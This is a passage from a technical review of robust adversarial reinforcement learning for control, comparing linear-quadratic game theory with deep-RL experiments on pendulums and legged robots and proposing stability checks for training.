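The online algorithm is closer to real operation because it learns from one continuing run. But its certificate does not cover the true system early in training, so the starting model must be good enough to keep the machine stable. Guaranteeing safety for policy iteration would require a bound on the estimation errors that holds from the first update. The sampled gradient methods are therefore best suited to a simulator, with a separate robustness test before anyone uses the controller on a machine.

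| Method | Setting | Access to the system | Starting requirement | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested natural gradient of Zhang and colleagues | fixed number of steps | rollouts with chosen disturbances | gains that are robust over the horizon | all updated gains stay robust over the horizon with high probability; ε⁻⁵ without the adversary's rollouts |
| Nested natural gradient of Wu, one-point | fixed number of steps | rollouts with chosen disturbances | gains that are robust over the horizon | same robustness; ε⁻³ for the average squared size of E, ε⁻² for the last controller's excess cost |
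| Nested natural gradient of Wu, two-point | fixed number of steps | pairs of rollouts under identical noise | gains that are robust over the horizon | same robustness; ε⁻² for the average squared size of E |
| Controller-led policy iteration with errors | endless game | estimates of each update from data | robustly stabilizing gain | gains stay near the equilibrium if the errors are small enough; no sample count |
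| Critic-free policy iteration of Wu, Zhu and Su | endless game in continuous time | data instead of a model | stabilizing pair of gains | same sequence of gains as simultaneous policy iteration |
| Online algorithm of Wang and colleagues | endless game with random noise | one continuing run, with control of both inputs | model that passes the tests, and initial gains | regret of order √T under persistent excitation; stability certified only for the surrogate |

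## What do these results imply for deep adversarial training?

The LQ theorems do not cover neural network policies, but some of the reasoning behind them carries over. Most deep setups limit the adversary's force, which rules out both failures of the one-dimensional system in their original form. Training can still weaken a robust controller, though, and the limit protects much less when the controller's own force is also limited. Experiments on simulated robots are consistent with this, since strong adversaries did the clearest harm on pendulums, which are hard to stabilize.

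The calculations for the one-dimensional system below are our own, as are the comparisons between the LQ game and deep training.

### A force limit instead of an effort penalty

Pinto and colleagues limited the adversary's force but did not penalize its use. Suppose the adversary in the one-dimensional system can push with a force of at most 1. Each push moves the state by at most 0.15, and under K = −4.6 the state would shrink to 0.63 of its size at every step without a push. If the state starts at rest, it therefore stays below 0.15/(1 − 0.63), or about 0.41, whatever the adversary does.

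The adversary therefore cannot drive the state to infinity, which was the first failure, but it can still keep the state away from zero. With L = 3.27, small states grow by 12 percent per step until the adversary's push reaches its limit, and the state then settles near 0.41.

In the second failure, the controller lowered its cost by exploiting the adversary's effort penalty. Without that penalty, the controller's cost is x² + u², which is never negative and rises as the loop approaches instability, so descent no longer makes the loop unstable.

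Training can still make the controller less robust. For example, if L = −2.56, the adversary's reply to K = −6.6, and states are small enough that the push stays within its limit, the controller's best gain is −4.23. The undisturbed loop is stable, with a factor of 0.80, but its H-infinity norm rises from 1.37 at the start to 3.2. As in the alternating run from K = −6.4, the new gain is too weak once the adversary's pushes change direction.

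A force limit also changes which controller is best. Pushing carries no penalty, so the adversary should always push as hard as it can. In one dimension, the worst long-run average cost per step is then the square of the norm times the square of the force limit. For a limit of 1, this cost is 3.64 for K = −4.6, 1.17 for the equilibrium gain of −5.50 and 0.83 for K = −6. The best gain is therefore −6 for any limit, whereas the equilibrium gain of the LQ game depends on Rw.

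### When the controller has a force limit too

The bound of 0.41 assumes that the controller can react in proportion to the state, however large the state is, but real motors have a maximum force. If both players have a force limit of 1, the controller can recover against a constant full-force push only from states below (0.45 − 0.15)/1.7, or about 0.18. Above that, the state grows faster than the controller can correct it.

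From rest, a constant push of 1 moves the system with K = −4.6 through states of 0.15, 0.24 and 0.36, and the state then grows without bound. With K = −6, the state stays at 0.15. A weaker constant push of 0.5 would not reveal the problem with K = −4.6, because it moves the state only to about 0.20, where the controller is still below its force limit. If the adversary's limit is above 1.11, no controller with a limit of 1 can keep the state bounded against every disturbance.

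The same disturbance can thus be harmless in one state and unrecoverable in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. A robot can recover from a strong disturbance in open space, but the same disturbance may make the bridge impossible to cross, even after unlimited training. If the bridge is the only route, the adversary must be weaker there for the controller to have anything to learn.

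### Discounting and short episodes

The LQ game sums costs over an infinite horizon without discounting them. Deep RL usually applies a discount, for example weighting a cost t steps ahead by 0.99ᵗ. With this discount, a one-dimensional loop with factor m has finite cost whenever 0.99m² is below 1, so m can be as large as about 1.005. A finite cost therefore no longer proves that the loop is stable.

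A discounted LQ game is equivalent to an undiscounted one in which A, B and C are multiplied by √0.99. The convergence theorems apply to this rescaled system, so they guarantee only that the true state grows by less than about 0.5 percent per step. This makes little difference in the worked example, because the uncontrolled state nearly triples each step and any reasonable gain must strongly counteract this growth. But a slow instability can go uncorrected. If the uncontrolled state grows by 0.4 percent per step and control is penalized heavily enough, the best discounted controller leaves the machine unstable.

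Short episodes have a similar effect. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained controllers for simulated pendulums with a discount of 0.99 and episodes of at most four seconds. Episodes on their single pendulum have 100 control steps. A deviation that grew by 0.5 percent per step would be only 1.6 times as large at the end of an episode, so this instability would barely affect the episode's cost. After a minute, the deviation would be about 1,800 times as large, if the motion stayed linear that long.

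Many deep setups also give falls a finite penalty. On the double pendulum of Lee and Lee, an episode ends with a one-time cost of 10 when the tip drops to a height of one metre. A fixed penalty removes the protection that the coercive cost provides in LQR. If a policy's expected cost of staying upright exceeds 10, it can lower its cost by falling.

### What linearization supports

Near an operating point, a smooth policy acts like a gain and a smooth machine like a linear system, so the local convergence result for small gradient steps extends to networks whose outputs depend smoothly on their parameters. The cross terms between the players still cancel, and parameter changes that leave both gains unchanged do no harm to first order. The extension holds only if the training data come from near the operating point. A network uses the same parameters everywhere, so an update that improves its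 behaviour far away can also change its gain near the operating point.

The argument also holds only if the adversary's policy is smooth. An adversary with a force limit and no effort penalty does best by switching between full force in one direction and full force in the other, so its policy can jump at the operating point, where the linear analysis would start. With a quadratic effort penalty, the best policy near the operating point is proportional to the state, and the local theory applies. Neither case supports a claim about a legged robot whose feet make and break contact.

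### What Pinto and colleagues meant by stability

Pinto and colleagues claim that RARL makes training more stable, which seems to contradict the LQ failures. They base this claim on a comparison with ordinary RL. For each of their five machines, they trained 50 policies with different random seeds, using small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. On the inverted pendulum, both methods earned similar rewards. On the other four, RARL had a higher average reward and varied less between seeds, even in tests without an adversary.

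"Stability" here means that training produces similar results from one seed to the next, not that the state decays. Training can be consistent and still leave the loop unstable, because a slow instability may not show up in the reward from a short episode. The two results also concern different games, since RARL has no effort penalty. So the LQ failures and the reward gains reported in the experiments don't contradict each other.

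They also tested robustness by freezing each controller and training a new adversary against it. RARL's controllers performed better, as one would expect, since they had trained against similar adversaries. The adversaries behaved much like the one in the LQ game. When the cart stood still and the pole was tilted, the adversary pushed to increase the tilt, as a positive L in the one-dimensional system pushes the state away from zero.

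### Where strong adversaries cause trouble

The 2020 study that found the LQ failures, *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, partly motivated a 2022 paper, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*. In the 2022 paper, Zhai and colleagues compared five methods on four simulated machines, using proximal policy optimization (PPO) for all of them. After training, they scaled the masses of two body parts by factors between 0.1 and 1.9, giving 100 combinations. The table shows the percentage of combinations in which a controller failed in fewer than 2 percent of episodes, averaged over seven seeds.

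| Method | Pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without an adversary | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| Adversary acting on the motors | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Random masses during training | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| Zhai and colleagues' constrained method | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

RARL did better than plain PPO on every machine, so alternating training often helps at a moderate force limit. Zhai and colleagues then varied the limit from 1.3 to 5.8. On both pendulums, RARL's success rate fell steeply once the adversary was strong enough, and the controllers no longer learned to stabilize the pendulum. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that is hard to destabilize, the limit made no significant difference. On the one-legged Hopper, the results fluctuated without a clear trend.

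The pendulum results resemble the calculation with two force limits, where a slightly stronger adversary can make recovery impossible. They do not show that RARL's updates drove the loop across a stability boundary, which is what happened in the LQ game. An adversary that knocks the pendulum over immediately leaves the controller with very little useful data, and that alone could slow learning.

Lee and Lee found a similar contrast between their two pendulums, using 20 seeds per method. They trained RARL in alternating blocks of 10 episodes, then removed the adversary and tested each controller under a constant sideways force. At forces up to 2 on the double pendulum, RARL did worse than ordinary RL trained with random pushes. At a force of 4, RARL did better, and its average cost of 5.13 was the lowest of the six comparison methods, though Lee and Lee's own method reached 2.63.

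On the single pendulum, RARL had the lowest average cost both without a force and under the largest force, but its cost was nearly the same as ordinary RL's (0.59 against 0.61 without a force). Lee and Lee's method had a higher average cost in both tests, although the difference was not statistically significant. Apparently, the adversary doesn't need to be carefully restrained when the pendulum is easy to stabilize.

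### Ways to restrain the adversary

Zhai and colleagues restrain both players with a learned version of the inequality in the Bounded Real Lemma. They replace xᵀPx with a function F, which a neural network learns, and ask that on average

F(next state) − F(state) ≤ ½(λ²‖w‖ − ‖r‖)

where w is the disturbance, r is the reward signal and λ sets the permitted amplification. A penalty term based on this inequality enters the objectives of both the controller and the adversary.

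Their theorem requires F to be nonnegative, but they train F to match the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action. Advantages average to zero, so some are negative unless all are zero. The theorem therefore does not cover the algorithm they ran, and the evidence for the method is experimental. The method's success rate stayed high at force limits where RARL's collapsed.

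The controllers from this method also worked on a real quadcopter, which flew through two racing gates with a payload of up to 98.68 grams. Their tracking errors were smaller than a conventional controller's in pitch and roll but larger in yaw. The flights did not include a RARL controller, so they don't show how much the constraint contributed.

An effort penalty is the easiest restraint on the adversary to relate to the LQ game. Lee and Lee's earlier *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* subtracts η²‖w‖² from the cost at every step, as setting Rw = γ²I does there. Both players take one gradient step at a time. The algorithm raises η when the estimated total cost is positive and lowers it when negative, so the adversary grows stronger as the controller improves.

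This rule resembles the gradual lowering of Rw but does not test the controller's norm first. A negative total may mean the controller is robust, or only that the adversary is still poorly trained, so η can fall before the controller is ready. The controller's objective also contains the adversary's penalty, which caused the second failure. A force limit would bound this incentive.

Long and colleagues use a related constraint for their four-legged robot. They require the total cost to stay below η times the total force, and they train the disturber to maximize the difference between the two. Their η is not the attenuation level γ of the LQ game, because they count the size of the force and not its square. In their tests, the trained policy followed commands better than the comparison policies under several kinds of disturbance. It also ran on two real robots, one of which walked on its hind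 legs while heavy objects hit it.

The newer method in *Taming the Adversary* has no fixed penalty weight. The adversary maximizes the ratio J₁/J₂, where J₁ is the discounted total cost and J₂ the discounted sum of squared forces. To see how this relates to the LQ game, one can multiply the gradient of the logarithm of the ratio by J₁, which gives

∇J₁ − (J₁/J₂)∇J₂

This is the gradient of a game with an effort penalty weighted by the current ratio J₁/J₂. The weight rises with the damage the adversary does per unit of squared force. The controller's update omits J₂, so the controller gains nothing from the adversary's effort. That removes the cause of the second LQ failure, but the updates are no longer those of a zero-sum game.

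The one-dimensional system also shows a weakness of the ratio. With fixed gains and no noise, the cost is (1 + K²) times the sum of x², and the squared force is L² times the same sum. Their ratio, (1 + K²)/L², grows without limit as L goes to zero, so the adversary would stop pushing. In practice, Lee and Lee add 1 to both denominators in the update. When J₁ and J₂ are both well below 1, this makes the rule close to a fixed effort penalty of 1, so the adversary still has an incentive to push.

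On the double pendulum, their controllers did well at moderate forces. At a force of 4, the controllers fell in 8 percent of episodes, compared with at least 54 percent for the comparison methods. At a force of 6, above the training limit of 5, they fell in 78 percent of episodes, and their advantage in cost over RARL was only marginally significant. When the masses were varied instead, their average cost was not statistically distinguishable from that of controllers trained with random pushes.

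The comparison with RARL also changes both the ratio and the length of the turns. The new method updates both players throughout each episode, while RARL alternates in blocks. The improvement may come from the ratio, the shorter turns or both. The LQ results give a reason to suspect that the shorter turns help, because one-step updates converged from starting gains at which long turns failed.

Training can also penalize the adversary for each attack, whatever its size. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed penalty λ at every time step in which the adversary interferes. The adversary distorts the robot's observations, actions and motor torques within set limits. In a test on whole-body motion, performance rose as λ increased from 0.001 to 0.1, then fell as λ increased to 10. The adversary attacked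 almost indiscriminately when the penalty was low, and too rarely to teach the policy much when it was high.

An adversary that attacked at every step also made the policy overcautious. Zhang, Cao and colleagues found that, at high attack limits, the undisturbed robot performed worse after such training than after training with random perturbations. The LQ game has the same trade-off between robustness and undisturbed performance.

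### Starting point and schedule

Zhang, Cao and colleagues start from a pretrained walking policy and a random adversary, then update the two in alternating blocks. The LQ results imply that this initialization is safer than RARL's random one only if the policy already tolerates the adversary.

On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, they compared the result with a policy trained under random perturbations, using 20 trials on each terrain.

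| Terrain | Random perturbations | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The differences on slopes and stairs are unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.03 and 0.02), but those on the other terrains could be. The experiment is good evidence that a learned adversary can be useful on hardware. It does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because it includes no policy trained against the adversary from a random initialization.

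The evidence for gradual schedules is more direct. Long and colleagues report that very severe disturbances early in training can undermine it, and that disturbances that stay too weak leave the final policy less robust. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) increased the adversary's strength in steps of different sizes, and steps of 0.25 led to higher and steadier rewards than steps of 1 or 2. That adversary falsified the drone's sensor readings and applied no force, so the result supports gradual schedules in general more than any specific step size.

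A schedule can also depend on how well the policy is doing. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) compared a perturbation probability that rose steadily with one that followed the policy's performance. The steady rise made the policy worse under normal conditions, and the adaptive schedule reduced this loss. Schott and colleagues adapt the adversary to each state. They choose attacks that still let the controller achieve a return a set fraction of the way from the worst case to the best undisturbed return. In tests with attacks on observations, intermediate fractions gave better results than a fixed or randomly drawn attack strength.

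Gradual training is also common without an adversary. *ADAPT* (2026) first trains a humanoid to walk undisturbed and then applies increasing forces. Since nobody optimizes these forces against the policy, the method avoids the instability of a two-player game but may miss the most damaging pushes.

There is less evidence for robot arms. *HyperSim* (2026) tested policies while a person abruptly moved the target object. Policies trained on adversarially generated trajectories succeeded in 60 percent of trials, compared with 25 percent for those trained without them. The adversary supplied training data but did not learn alongside the policy, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether joint training converges.

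### Are the LQ results too special?

The LQ failures may not carry over to deep training. They require both an adversary with no force limit and training turns long enough for one player to reach the edge of stability, and deep training usually has neither. RARL has also worked in practice. It outperformed PPO on all four machines that Zhai and colleagues tested, and it did as well as any other method on Lee and Lee's single pendulum.

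The counterexamples do not show how often a deep training run will fail. Requiring a formal certificate before every run would make little sense, because none exists for most robots.

But the argument from force limits ignores that the controller is limited too, so even a bounded push can send an unstable system beyond recovery. The LQ analysis also suggests expecting trouble on machines with little margin between normal operation and loss of control. The force sweep by Zhai and colleagues is consistent with this, showing a sharp decline on the pendulums and none on HalfCheetah. This supports using LQ results to choose what to test and measure, but not to predict the outcome of a particular run.

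### Practical checks

The LQ results and the deep experiments suggest four checks, which have different levels of support.

| Check | In the LQ game | In deep training |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a policy that tolerates a weak adversary | proved sufficient for the double-loop scheme | conjecture, though some methods do it |
| Raise the adversary's strength gradually | proved safe if each stage starts from a robustly stabilizing gain | supported by experiments |
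| Take small controller steps against a well-trained adversary | proved from a robustly stabilizing start | conjecture |
| Log stability and amplification as well as reward | proved that cost alone can miss instability | conjecture that this gives early warning |

For the first check, an engineer can train the policy without disturbances, freeze it, and train a weak adversary against it until the adversary stops improving. If the machine still works, joint training can begin at that strength; otherwise, the adversary should be weaker. A stabilizing linear controller always passes against a weak enough adversary, and so does a nonlinear controller that brings the machine back after any sufficiently small disturbance.

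The same test can determine when to increase the adversary's strength. Before each increase, a new adversary is trained at the higher strength against the frozen policy, and the increase goes ahead only if the policy still performs acceptably. This takes more simulation than a fixed schedule, but it avoids mistaking the effect of a poorly trained adversary for robustness, which is the weakness of adjusting η based on the current total cost.

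The third check seems to conflict with some practice in deep adversarial training. Zhai and colleagues mention earlier work that stabilizes training by updating the adversary less often, whereas the double-loop scheme trains it almost to its best reply before each controller step. Both approaches can make sense. A fully trained adversary causes the first LQ failure if the controller is not yet robust, so updating the adversary less often helps. Once the controller is robust, a fully trained adversary gives a reliable direction for the next small step. None of the deep experiments above varies the ratio of adversary updates to controller updates while keeping everything else fixed, so the best ratio for neural networks is unknown.

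For the last check, three measurements go beyond the training reward:

- **Long runs.** Run the frozen policy without discounting for much longer than a training episode, and record whether deviations grow.
- **Local stability.** Estimate the linear model around the operating point from small changes in the state, and compute the spectral radius of the closed loop. This works for standing or hovering. A walking robot needs the same calculation over a whole stride.
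- **Amplification.** Start from rest, train a new adversary against the frozen policy, and divide the total cost by the total squared force. The square root estimates the amplification if the cost is quadratic, and it can only be too low, because a better adversary might do more damage.

The amplification test should cover several force limits. With K = −4.6 and a controller limit of 1, a constant push of 0.5 gives an amplification approaching 1.91, as in the linear system, but a push of 1 makes the state grow without bound.
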